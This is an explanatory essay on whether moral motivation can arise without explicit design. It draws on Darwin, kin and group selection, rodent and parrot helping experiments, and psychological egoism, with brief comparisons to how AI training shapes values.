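# Can moral values emerge without explicit design, and does the human case support this?

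## What would it mean for moral values to arise without design?

Some people give up a great deal for strangers. Couples adopt unrelated children. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, a woman receives a letter from UNICEF asking for money to feed children in Darfur, and she sends a cheque to people who will never know her name. Such generosity is puzzling because natural selection, which shaped human minds, has no aims or foresight. Inherited traits become more common when they lead to more copies of the genes behind them, whether those traits make people kind or cruel.

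Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* that genes do not literally try to do anything, so biologists are using a metaphor when they sometimes describe "selfish" genes as trying to spread themselves. Nobody, then, set out to make human beings moral, yet many are, at least some of the time. Some people conclude that other minds, including artificial ones, could also come to care about others without anyone programming them to. That conclusion combines several claims, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "moral" and "without design".

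### Knowing, helping and caring

A con artist befriends a lonely widower. He reads the widower's moods better than the man's children do. He brings soup, mends the boiler and keeps the widower company on the anniversary of his wife's death. If asked whether it is wrong to cheat a grieving man out of his savings, the con artist would say yes and could explain why. In the spring he empties the widower's account and leaves.

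The con artist has moral knowledge, since he can tell right from wrong. His soup and his repairs are prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, whatever its motive. He lacks moral motivation, which means being moved to act by others' welfare, or by a moral norm, for its own sake. The puzzle about undesigned morality is mostly about this motivation. A mind could know every moral rule and help people daily, yet abandon them as soon as helping no longer served its own interests.

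Psychologists have looked for real people like the con artist among those with psychopathic traits. The idea that such people understand feelings well but don't let them guide their behaviour goes back to early descriptions of psychopathy, and *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023) cites pooled studies that largely support it. *Rational, emotional, or both?* similarly suggests that psychopathic people may be able to distinguish right from wrong but have too little motivation to act on it. The evidence is mixed, though. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites two meta-analyses that found significant deficits in both sharing and understanding feelings, with slightly larger deficits in sharing. Their moral knowledge may not be intact either. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear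 and Physical Harm* separated judgements about physical harm from judgements about emotional distress, and found that psychopathic traits did affect how people judged. The con artist is therefore useful for illustrating what the words mean, but may not accurately describe any actual group.

"Empathy" has so many meanings that narrower terms are safer. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) reports that one review found 43 distinct definitions. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without caring about it. Affective empathy is feeling something like what you see or believe another person to feel. *Empathy is not so perfect!* (Malbois and Hurst-Majno, 2022) gives the example of cringing when a needle goes into someone else's hand. Empathic concern is a feeling *for* someone in need, such as compassion or tenderness, and it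 does not require a matching emotion. For example, a nurse can feel tender towards a frightened child without being frightened herself.

Malbois and Hurst-Majno report the psychologist Daniel Batson's claim that empathic concern arises when someone both values a person and perceives that the person is in need. That fits the con artist fairly well. He sees the widower's need clearly, because his living depends on it, but he doesn't value the widower.

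"Altruism" has caused at least as much confusion, because biologists and philosophers use it to mean different things. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. A worker honeybee that dies stinging a mammal in defence of the hive is a biological altruist even if it has no thoughts or feelings. Psychological altruism is a motive whose final goal is another's welfare. Parents who want their daughter to thrive for her own sake are psychological altruists, but raising her well usually increases their own reproductive success, so it is typically not biological altruism.

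An explanation of why bees die for the hive therefore doesn't explain anybody's motives. Natural selection is competitive, but that doesn't mean kind motives must be fake. Okasha reports an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober that if good care of children brings an evolutionary advantage, parents who really care may well leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to.

Moral motivation is wider than altruism of either sort. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who holds back from advising her grown-up son because she thinks it isn't her place, although she fears that he will decide badly without her. She is acting on a moral norm, against what she takes to be his good. On the standard account in the encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the desire to do one's duty is neither self-interested nor altruistic. Some philosophers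 are stricter and reserve "morality" for creatures that judge how one ought to behave. For them, an ape that comforts another ape out of sympathy has at most a "proto-morality". Under the wider definition above, the ape has a simple kind of moral motivation. The choice of definition is partly about words, but it makes a large difference to how easily an animal or a machine could qualify as moral.

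### Degrees of design

Explicit design means that a designer states the values an agent is to have, and builds or trains it towards them. Many cases fall between explicit design and pure accident. One involves a reward signal, which is whatever strengthens the behaviour or thoughts that came before it, such as a treat for a dog or points for a computer program. The examples in this table are invented.

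| What somebody fixes in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| The values, written in directly | A programmer writes a hospital heating controller so that it ranks one cold patient as worse than any fuel bill |
| The values, stated and then trained towards | A scout leader announces that the troop looks after its youngest members, then praises and corrects the older ones until they do |
| Only a reward signal | An engineer gives simulated foragers points for food, with no rule about how they treat each other, and some of them start sharing |
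| Only the outcome | A farmer breeds from whichever dogs lose the fewest lambs, with no idea what goes on in the dogs' heads |
| Nothing | One of those dogs takes to guarding an orphaned duckling, which the farmer never wanted or checked for |

The heating controller and the scouts are cases of explicit design. Everything from the foragers down is undesigned to some degree, and that degree varies widely.

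Evolution works like the farmer's breeding, but without the farmer. It selects for reproductive success, an outcome nobody chose, and any psychology that leads to enough descendants will do. But evolution doesn't select for moral values as such, so one could also argue that human morality is more like the duckling. The case of the UNICEF donor shows how hard it is to tell. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that her generosity comes from a tendency that evolved in a different setting. Early humans had little friendly contact with outsiders, so even an undiscriminating readiness to help would mostly have benefited relatives and people who could return the favour. The same readiness now leads her to help people in Darfur, much as an ancient taste for fat leads people to eat fast food. A rival explanation is that she worked out her values by reflecting on them within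 her culture, without any specific evolved tendency behind them.

There is a similar dispute about moral judgement in general. The most common view is that the capacity for it is an adaptation, which spread because it helped its owners to reproduce. A minority view is that it is a by-product of general intelligence and comes from the ability to reflect. On either view, what people judge to be right or wrong could have a separate history. The ability to make moral judgements might be an adaptation, while their content comes from culture and argument. Or the ability might be a by-product, while evolutionarily old emotions shape most of the judgements people make. All of this remains largely speculative, because it is much easier to model how a trait could have evolved than to show that it did evolve that way.

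Child-rearing is partly designed. Parents state values and train their children in them, as the scout leader does. But the rewards they use depend on inborn likings that they did not choose, such as those for sweetness and company. Children also pick up attitudes that nobody meant to teach them, including some that their parents would rather they didn't have.

AI training is at least as mixed. Few people try to write values directly into a modern AI system. Companies that make chatbots describe the character they want and then train towards it, largely using human feedback, meaning people's judgements of the system's outputs. A chatbot's politeness is therefore a product of explicit design, even though no programmer typed it in. A program that learns a game purely from its score has only a reward signal. If either kind of training produces a habit that nobody wanted or looked for, that habit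 belongs in the same category as the duckling.

Much of the disagreement about whether values "emerge" comes from using the word in two senses. Two people can agree on every detail of how a company trained a chatbot to be polite and still disagree about whether its politeness emerged, because one means that no programmer wrote the values in and the other means that nobody was aiming at them. The human case is ambiguous in a similar way. Nobody was aiming at human morality when human brains evolved, but natural selection shaped those brains over a very long time, and each child then gets years of deliberate moral instruction. Anyone who argues from people to machines has to say which parts of that history the machine is supposed to share.

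The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz think that the history of a desire should affect what we call it. In their 2019 scheme, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire for another's good counts as "non-classical" altruism if a creature acquired it because having it brought rewards, and as "classical" altruism if it arose by accident. They are concerned that the rewarded desire originates partly in self-interest. The definition of psychological altruism given earlier depends only on the motive's final goal. That seems better for studying how caring can arise, because a definition that included origins would already contain part of the answer.

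### What a child learns from a biscuit tin

A reward signal only strengthens whatever came before it, so it isn't obvious how it could lead to anything like caring. Explaining this requires two further ideas, both of which can be illustrated by a small child in a kitchen.

A child reaches into a tin and eats a biscuit. The sweetness is a reward signal that makes her more likely to reach for the tin again. Over the next few weeks she learns where the tin is kept, that the lid rattles, and that her father comes in from the next room when he hears it. She now has a world model, a learned internal representation of her surroundings, including other people.

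Then she passes a bakery and sees a kind of cake she has never eaten, and she wants it badly. She hasn't tasted it yet, so the reward signal can't be causing her desire. She has learned to predict how rewarding a situation will be, and her predictions extend to situations she has never experienced. Such a predictor is called a learned reward model, and extending its predictions to new situations is called generalisation.

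Suppose her little brother drops his biscuit in the sink. Her world model represents him and his loss, and her reward model has learned that losing a biscuit is bad. If the reward model applies to his situation as well as her own, his loss may seem bad to her too, and she may offer him half of her biscuit. She would then care about him without a parent having instilled that care. But she could just as easily understand his loss, feel nothing about it, and finish her biscuit. We can't tell from the definitions alone which will happen.

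### Darwin's conjecture

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin made the best-known early argument that a conscience can arise without a designer. He proposed that any animal with well-marked social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellectual powers were about as developed as a human's.

Darwin started from the social instincts, which lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy for them and do them services, though only within its own group. Next he added memory and reflection. An animal with a powerful mind constantly recalls what it has done. Hunger is strong while it lasts but hard to recall vividly once the animal has eaten, whereas the social instinct is always there. So an animal that once took food instead of helping a companion can later barely remember the hunger but still feels the attachment, and it is dissatisfied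 with itself. Darwin took this dissatisfaction to be the root of conscience. Language then allows the community to express its wishes about how each member ought to act, and habit reinforces all of this.

In Darwin's account, caring comes from the social instincts, which intelligence then turns into something like a conscience. His conjecture therefore implies nothing about an intelligent mind that never had social instincts, and anyone who cites him for the view that intelligence alone produces morality leaves out the social instincts he also required. A weakness in the argument is that, although hunger may fade, grudges and ambitions can last for decades, so it is unclear why an animal looking back would always side with its sympathy over its resentment. Darwin could reply that sympathy is more constant than resentment in social animals, but that is an empirical claim about particular animals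 and would need to be checked.

Darwin thought a conscience could differ greatly from the human one. If people lived under precisely the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These people would still have a conscience in his sense, because they would feel a conflict between stronger and weaker impulses and regret following the wrong one, though for them the wrong one might be an impulse to show mercy.

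Darwin answered two of his critics in his second edition of 1874. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had used female infanticide for this, so he doubted that the bee's method would be milder. The writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that Darwin's theory would reverse the principles of social duty. He answered that the bee's instincts had arisen for the good of its community, and he evidently thought that this made them social duties.

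Sidgwick's objection assumed that a creature which thinks hard enough can see past the instincts it started with. Darwin replied by criticizing human practice, which doesn't really settle the matter, because many people who now condemn infanticide came to that view partly by thinking about it. If Sidgwick was right, intelligent beings with very different origins might end up with similar values, whereas if Darwin was right, their values will go on reflecting the instincts they began with.

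### Possible, explained, or usual

At least three claims go under the heading of "morality can emerge", and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that moral motivation can arise without design. A single good case would establish this, and humans look like one, provided that they care about others for the others' sake and that "undesigned" refers to their evolution, not their upbringing.

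A stronger claim is that some known mechanism produces moral motivation. Supporting it requires a testable account of how people come to care, not just the observation that they do. Darwin sketched one such account, which combines social instincts, memory and public opinion. The example of the child whose reward model extends to her brother is a sketch of another. A tested mechanism would be far more useful than a bare possibility, because researchers could then check whether an octopus or a computer program has the necessary parts.

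The strongest claim is that moral motivation is the usual result of intelligence, so we should expect it in a new kind of mind unless something goes wrong. Humans alone are poor evidence for this because they share one evolutionary history, which makes them closer to a single observation than to billions. Arguments about artificial minds often move from the claim that caring is possible to the claim that it is usual, with little justification.

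Whether the resulting values are *correct* is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an empirical sense of "morality", the judgements and feelings that creatures actually have, from a normative sense, which concerns how one ought to live. The sacred duties of Darwin's bee-people would be a morality in the empirical sense, but explaining where they came from would not show that anyone ought to follow them.

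The two questions are related in one way. We normally explain someone's belief that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 by her reasons, such as a proof, rather than by her evolutionary past. If there are moral truths, and if reasoning can find them in a similar way, then minds of many different origins could converge on them, which makes Sidgwick's superior bee more believable. Philosophers still dispute both conditions. Even if both hold, the immediate result would be moral knowledge, which the con artist already has without having moral values.

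## How did natural selection, which has no aims, produce animals that help one another?

Darwin explained conscience as a product of social instincts, so a full account also has to explain how those instincts evolved. An animal that gives away food has less for its own young, so a gene that makes animals generous seems bound to become less common than one that makes them stingy. Biologists have identified several ways natural selection can still favor generosity, none of which requires foresight.

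### Helping relatives

Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. A gene that makes an animal help her sister can therefore spread through the sister's young, even if the helper has fewer young herself. Biologists call this kin selection. In the 1960s William Hamilton, then a student in London, worked out when such a gene will spread. The Brains Blog's *Relatedness and altruism* gives his rule as:

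*rb > c*

Here *c* is how many fewer offspring the helper has as a result of helping, and *b* is how many more the recipient has. The relatedness *r* is roughly the chance that the helper and the recipient inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent shared ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

Suppose an animal gives up food that would have let it raise one more offspring, and the relative who eats the food raises three more. If the relative is a full sibling, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring the giver lost, so a gene for giving spreads. If the relative is a cousin, 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene becomes rarer. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra offspring for the gene to spread.

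Worker honeybees are the usual example of animals that help one another. Male bees, ants and wasps hatch from unfertilised eggs, so full sisters share three quarters of their genes on average, while a mother shares only half with her daughters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this could have led to sterile workers, since a worker spreads more copies of her genes by helping her mother produce sisters than by having daughters of her own. Other facts complicate this explanation. Sisters share only a quarter of their genes with their brothers, honeybee queens mate with many males, and termites have sterile workers without this genetic system.

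Animals don't need to calculate *r* to help their kin. A reed warbler feeds any chick that gapes in its nest, usually its own but occasionally a cuckoo.

In 2010 the biologists Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson claimed that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and more than a hundred biologists then defended it, as Birch describes in *Hamilton's Rule and its Discontents*. Birch separates two versions of the rule. The special version needs restrictive assumptions, such as that help from two siblings is worth exactly twice as much as help from one. The general version avoids these by treating cost and benefit as statistical averages over a population, but critics doubt that such a flexible formula explains much. The sums above use the special version, so they are best read as an illustration.

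### Helping those who might help back

Unrelated animals can gain by taking turns helping each other. Suppose that each time one of two neighbours helps the other, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. If both help, each gains 2 per round. A cheat that takes help and gives none gains 3, but only once if its neighbour stops helping those who didn't help last time.

Whether cheating does better than helping depends on *w*, the chance that the two will meet again after each round. A partnership lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, so faithful partners each gain an average of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*), while the cheat gets *b*. Helping therefore does better when *w* is greater than *c/b*, which is one third here. With an even chance of meeting again, faithful partners average 4 and the cheat gets 3. If the chance is one in four, faithful partners average about 2.7, so cheating does better.

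This shows only that cooperation can last once it has begun. In a population of cheats, a lone reciprocator loses 1 and gets nothing back, so universal cheating is stable too. Reciprocity may have started among relatives who were already helping each other. It usually also requires animals to recognise individuals and remember what they did, although *Notes to Biological Altruism* (Okasha, 2013) mentions an exception for animals that deal with only one or a few partners in their whole lives. The philosopher Philip Kitcher doubts that early humans played enough of these repeated two-player games for the standard models to explain much about them.

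Successful reciprocity isn't biological altruism in the strict sense, because the helper gains more than it loses over its lifetime. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* notes that biologists typically call a trait "altruistic" if it involves any loss to the individual, even when there is no net loss.

A third party can also return the help. In a simple model where bystanders help only those with a good reputation, selection favors helping when the chance that others know your record exceeds *c/b*, almost the same condition as before. Reputation therefore supports helping best where information about past behavior spreads easily, and human gossip spreads it widely.

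Another mechanism is partner choice, in which an animal leaves a partner that treats it badly. Small reef fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish but would rather eat their mucus, and a larger fish that gets bitten may go to another cleaner. Partner choice is especially relevant to motives, because somebody who helps only when it benefits them is a poor companion on a dangerous hunt or during a long illness. If animals can tell, even imperfectly, who will stay loyal when loyalty requires sacrifice, then real attachment to others could help an animal attract better partners. But a good imitation of attachment could do the same, as the con artist and the widower showed.

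### Helping the group

A third idea is that generous groups outlast selfish ones. Many biologists assumed this until the 1960s, when George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between groups is an inherently weak force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematical models also seemed to show that it would matter only under a narrow range of conditions. The main problem is free riders, who benefit from a group's generosity without helping in return and so outbreed the generous members.

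An invented example shows why the argument didn't end there. Two groups have 100 members each, and each member has a baseline of one offspring. A helper gives up one offspring and creates a benefit of three, spread evenly across its group.

| | Helpers, before and after | Non-helpers, before and after | Helpers' share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80, 192 | 20, 68 | 80%, 74% |
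| Group B | 20, 12 | 80, 128 | 20%, 9% |
| Both together | 100, 204 | 100, 196 | 50%, 51% |

Helpers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more helpers grows much faster. Someone who looked only at the bottom row might conclude that helping was good for the individual. Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who revived group selection in their 1998 book *Unto Others*, call this mistake the averaging fallacy. Sesardic discusses the charge in *Altruism*, his review of the book.

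The gain depends on helpers being clustered together, and if the groups never break up and re-form, free riders will eventually take over both groups. Many theorists now regard kin selection and group selection as two ways of calculating the same effect, since in both cases helping spreads only if its benefits fall mostly on other helpers. Others maintain that competition between groups is a separate cause that calculations based on kinship obscure.

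Culture may divide people into distinct groups more effectively than genes do. Newcomers to a village bring their genes but often adopt the local customs, and villagers punish those who don't. Neighbouring groups can therefore keep different norms while mixing genetically. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and estimated that the cultural differences between them were at least ten times as large as the genetic ones. Selection between groups therefore has more scope to act on culture than on genes, but this doesn't show that it made people cooperative. Sceptics point out that norms also spread through conquest and because people copy the rich, and neither process need favour kindness.

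Kitcher combines several of these ideas in an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines. Early humans lived in mixed groups somewhat like those of chimpanzees. Weak individuals did better in coalitions but couldn't calculate whom to join, and a blind tendency to respond to a companion's wishes served them well enough. Because this tendency was unreliable, they had to spend a lot of time making peace, as chimpanzees do with long bouts of grooming. The ability to follow norms, backed by guilt and resentment, then made larger and more stable groups possible, and morality developed further through thousands of years of cultural change. The account is plausible, but the evidence for each step is mostly indirect.

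### Why help from the heart?

This arithmetic does not include feelings. Selection acts on what animals do, so if two psychologies produced exactly the same behaviour and required the same resources, it could not favour one over the other.

Sober and Wilson thought that the psychologies would produce different behavior. They hoped that evolution could settle a question that, in their view, laboratory psychology had failed to settle. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports their complaint that someone can always explain a kind act by an internal reward, such as feeling good about having done it.

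Sober and Wilson concentrated on parents. Children need years of care, so natural selection must have produced parents who want to give it. Parents might want their child's welfare for its own sake. Or they might be hedonists, who ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but who feel good when the child thrives and bad when it suffers. Or they might have both kinds of motive. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that an altruistic mind would be harder to evolve or take more energy to run than a hedonistic one, and they thought it would be more reliable.

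Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, rejects all of their reasons. One is that the link between believing that a child is in trouble and feeling bad about it will sometimes fail, and must also produce feelings of the right strength. Stich replies that fear has the same weaknesses, since a tiger on the path has to frighten you much more than the prospect of a stubbed toe. Evolution could in principle have produced a plain desire to take cover instead, but it still produced fear. He credits Edouard Machery with the further point that an altruistic parent has other basic desires too, so concern for the child would also need careful adjustment to outweigh them most of the time.

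Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are safer than one, just as a spacecraft is safer with backup systems. But backups use resources, and evolution often doesn't produce them. For example, people have only one heart.

Their best argument concerns learning. Suppose a father gets up for a crying baby only because he expects to feel better afterwards. After a month of broken nights, he notices that he feels terrible whether he gets up or not. If he learns from experience, he should start staying in bed. A father who simply wants the baby to be well doesn't depend on that expectation, so losing it gives him no reason to stop. Stich grants that this argument is powerful, but adds that the first father, a hedonist, must also work out why getting up didn't make him feel better. The father may have chosen the wrong way to soothe the baby.

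Stich answers that some belief-like states hardly respond to evidence. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and believing a false theory about those rules doesn't change how they talk. If "I'll feel bad unless I help my child" were just as hard to revise, a hedonistic parent would be as dependable as an altruistic one. Evolution has often protected useful representations from revision, so it could have protected this one. Stich claims only that the evolutionary argument leaves open whether parents are hedonists.

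He seems right about that, but his reply works less well for a hedonistic parent who acts to escape distress they already feel, as some parents might. Such a parent could have a fixed belief that helping will end the distress and still notice that earplugs would end it too. Evolution would also have to remove these other escapes or keep the parent from noticing them, and a direct concern for the child then starts to look simpler. Psychologists have designed experiments on people around such escapes.

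Even if Sober and Wilson were right, their account would explain care for offspring but not care for others. The primatologist Frans de Waal, quoted in National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, thinks that helping in mammals grew out of maternal care.

A 2026 study of mice supports part of this. The neuroscientist Weizhe Hong told UCLA Health that the brain circuits mice use to care for their young also drive them to comfort distressed adults. According to the abstract of a talk at Peking University by a member of his team, parenting and grooming others use some of the same cells in the medial preoptic area, a region deep in the brain. Both also require the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. This doesn't show that pleasure is the goal, because animals need reward chemistry to pursue nearly any goal.

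### Rats that free their cagemates

In the best-known experiment on helping in rodents, reported in *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) locked a rat in a narrow restrainer in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam around it, once a day for 12 days. The free rat could open the door by tipping it over, which took some force. The researchers didn't train the rats to do this or reward them with food. If the free rat hadn't opened the door after a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway so that the rat wouldn't give up trying.

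By the final days, 23 of the 30 free rats were regularly opening the door, which took them about a week to learn. Only 5 of the 40 control rats did the same. The controls faced an empty restrainer, a restrainer holding a toy rat, or an empty restrainer with a free cagemate behind a perforated screen. In the main group, all six females learned to open the door, compared with 17 of the 24 males.

The rats may have opened the door only to get company. To test this, the experimenters changed the arena so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate space. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept opening it for a cagemate, but eventually stopped when the restrainer was empty. A desire for company could still explain this, because all nine had first spent 12 days learning that opening the door brought a companion, and the habit may have continued after the reward stopped.

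Other experiments give mixed evidence of concern. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, taught rats to open the door of a tube, then found that they opened it sooner and more often when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. Either concern or a wish for company could explain this. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue in ants, describes an experiment in which rats pulled a chain to let a companion out of water, even though the companion emerged in another chamber where they couldn't meet. It also reports a study in which rats that had freed cagemates later opened empty restrainers just as readily.

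It is also unclear whether the trapped animal needs rescuing. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, repeatedly locked male hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes. The hamsters kept spending time near the tube and walking back into it. But hamsters like burrows and live alone, so they may be a poor guide to rats. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues did record alarm calls in about 15% of their sound samples when a rat was trapped, compared with 3 to 5% in the empty and toy conditions.

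They also gave some rats a choice between two restrainers, one holding a cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. The rats opened both about equally fast and shared the chocolate in 52% of trials. Retellings have made the rats seem more selfless than this. *Animal empathy reconsidered* adapts the experiment into a test case in which a hungry rat frees her companion before going for the food, but the real rats showed no such priority. They left their companions an average of one and a half chips, which is more than a purely greedy animal would leave.

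On the whole, rats respond to another rat's situation and not just to a door. Whether they act for the other rat's sake is much less clear. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues themselves concluded that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat".

### Mice that tend unconscious companions

In early 2025 several laboratories reported that mice attend to a companion that has passed out. One team discovered this by accident, according to Scientific American. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, describe a stereotyped behaviour in which the mouse licks its companion's face, opens the companion's mouth and, in more than half of cases, pulls on its tongue. When the experimenters put a harmless object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the tongue-pulling removed it 80% of the time,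 according to Smithsonian Magazine. A separate team, Sun, Wu and Hong, also found in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* that the attention sped up recovery.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how a bystander mouse helps an anaesthetised one wake, in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*. Ten anaesthetised mice with a bystander got back on their feet sooner than nine left alone. Pinching the tongue by hand also woke mice faster, but pinching a paw or the back didn't. The researchers traced the tongue's effect to a nerve pathway that runs from it to an arousal centre in the brainstem.

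So the behaviour helps the unconscious mouse, but that doesn't tell us what the helper is trying to do. One researcher told OPB's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025) that the response must be instinctive, because the mice had never met an unconscious companion. Another thought it couldn't be just a reflex, because mice did it more for familiar companions than for strangers. But a mouse might just be more willing to put its face next to one it knows. Cao and colleagues found that only females did less tongue-pulling with strangers than with familiar companions.

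Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, found a more serious problem in the study by the group that made the accidental discovery. The experimenters laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs, and both groups received the treatment. They laid the "sleeping" mice on their bellies, and those received little of it. Mice rarely lie on their backs, so that posture and the open mouth may have been enough to trigger ordinary grooming. The video analysis also counted time in contact with the face as grooming, even if no licking took place. Arakawa adds that anyone who infers a wish to rescue from this behaviour should, by the same logic, infer murderous intent from cannibalism among laboratory mice.

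Swapping the postures would be an easy test. The studies also report different results for dead mice, since Cao and colleagues saw the behaviour only towards living ones. Until someone explains that difference, the findings are good evidence for an inborn behaviour that benefits others but weak evidence for a caring motive.

### Parrots, ravens and apes

Some birds help in ways that are harder to explain by posture or contact. In a 2020 experiment, Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern placed pairs of parrots in neighbouring compartments. One bird had tokens but couldn't trade them, and the other could trade tokens for food but had no tokens. African grey parrots spontaneously passed tokens to their neighbour. They passed significantly fewer when the neighbour was absent or couldn't trade, which suggests they weren't just playing with the tokens. They gave more to birds they had closer bonds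 with, and the receivers passed tokens in return when the roles switched. Blue-headed macaws, which are also parrots, passed hardly any.

Ravens are as clever as parrots by most measures, but in a similar experiment in 2015, Jorg Massen and colleagues found that young ravens generally didn't transfer tokens when they had nothing to gain. But azure-winged magpies, which also belong to the crow family and help to raise one another's chicks, will operate a device that delivers food to the rest of their group.

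Chimpanzees are more closely related to us, but the evidence that they help one another is mixed. Joan Silk and colleagues (2005) let them choose between feeding only themselves and getting the same food while also feeding a neighbour. They chose the second option no more often when there was a neighbour to benefit. But Felix Warneken and colleagues (2007) saw chimpanzees hand dropped objects to people without any reward, and release a chain so that another chimpanzee could reach food. In 2011 Victoria Horner and colleagues found that seven females, choosing between coloured tokens, preferred the one that also fed their partner.

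Claudio Tennie and colleagues (2016) suspected that some of this helping was a side effect of animals fiddling with apparatus. For some of their chimpanzees, working a device released food to a partner, and for others the same action kept food away. The chimpanzees worked it about equally often in both cases. Experiments without such a control now look less convincing, though this result doesn't account for every earlier finding.

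Helping in primates may depend more on how a species raises its young than on how clever it is. Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) gave 15 primate species, including human children, a device that brought food within reach of the group but not of the one who worked it. The best predictor of how readily members of a species fed the others was how much that species relies on helpers other than the mother to care for infants. Marmosets, small monkeys whose fathers and older siblings carry the babies, fed the others readily. Chimpanzees, whose mothers do nearly all the infant care, did so much less. Marmosets and tamarins are closely related, so their results aren't fully independent evidence. African grey parrots also help one another but breed in ordinary pairs, so shared childcare can't be the only way helping evolves.

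### Shared ancestors and separate origins

If humans and rats inherited helpfulness from the same ancestor, we learn more from rats about our own history than about how often helpfulness evolves. Cases where helping evolved separately are better evidence of how easily evolution produces it. The dates in this table are approximate.

| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | What the helping probably shares with ours |
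|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 6 to 8 million years ago | Nearly all of its ape background |
| Marmosets | 40 million years ago | A primate background, but shared childcare arose separately |
| Rats and mice | 80 to 90 million years ago | Circuits for mammalian parental care |
| Grey parrots | 320 million years ago | Some old brain chemistry, but the helping itself probably arose separately |
| Ants | Over 500 million years ago | Very little |

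The parrots are the most interesting of these because birds and mammals seem to have become devoted parents independently. Their common ancestor probably laid eggs and gave little care to its young. But parental care in both groups uses related hormones and many of the same brain structures, so the two cases are less independent than they first appear. Ants are about as independent a case as an animal can be, and some dig out nestmates that are stuck in sand, but this shows only that rescue can evolve, not that concern for others can. There may be just two lineages, the mammals and the birds, in which anything like a caring motive is a serious possibility, and the evidence for it is disputed in both. Separate origins will matter again for the objection that only moral beings would be around to ask about morality.

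Octopuses, by contrast, can open jars and solve mazes, and their large nervous systems evolved separately from ours, but most live alone. A mother guards her eggs, stops eating and dies around the time they hatch, so young octopuses grow up without parents. Many species eat their own kind. The mother's sacrifice fits Hamilton's rule, but this care hasn't extended to other octopuses, and there seems to be no good report of one helping another adult.

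As Darwin would have expected, octopuses are evidence against the idea that cleverness by itself makes an animal kind. But they are only one group of animals, and hardly anyone has tested them for helpfulness. They also die too young, and meet too seldom, to benefit from reciprocity. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave a few octopuses MDMA, a drug that makes people sociable, and the animals spent more time near a caged octopus. Perhaps octopuses have some of the abilities needed for social life but no occasion to use them. Nobody knows what a long-lived octopus that raised its young would be like.

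## Do people care about others for the others' sake?

A rat that frees its cagemate may want to help the cagemate or may only want its own distress to stop. Unlike rats, people can report their motives, but these reports are weak evidence because people sometimes misjudge their own motives and usually prefer the flattering ones.

Psychological egoism is the view that everything people do on purpose is ultimately for their own benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* illustrates it with Pam, who risks her life to rescue Jim from a burning building. According to the egoist, Pam wanted to feel like a hero or to avoid the reproaches she would have faced for leaving him, even if she didn't realise it. Egoism is a claim about people's motives, not a recommendation to be selfish. If it is true, nobody helps others for the others' sake or follows a moral norm for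 its own sake.

One argument for egoism is that helping feels good, so people help in order to get that feeling. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, point out that reaching almost any goal is pleasant. A runner is pleased to finish a marathon mainly because she wanted to finish it. Her pleasure can result from getting what she wanted without being what she wanted.

Egoists don't need that argument, though, because a kind act usually brings the helper several benefits, and an observer can't see which of them the helper was after. Even a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades may be trying to avoid a lifetime of guilt or expecting a reward in heaven, or he may have misjudged the danger.

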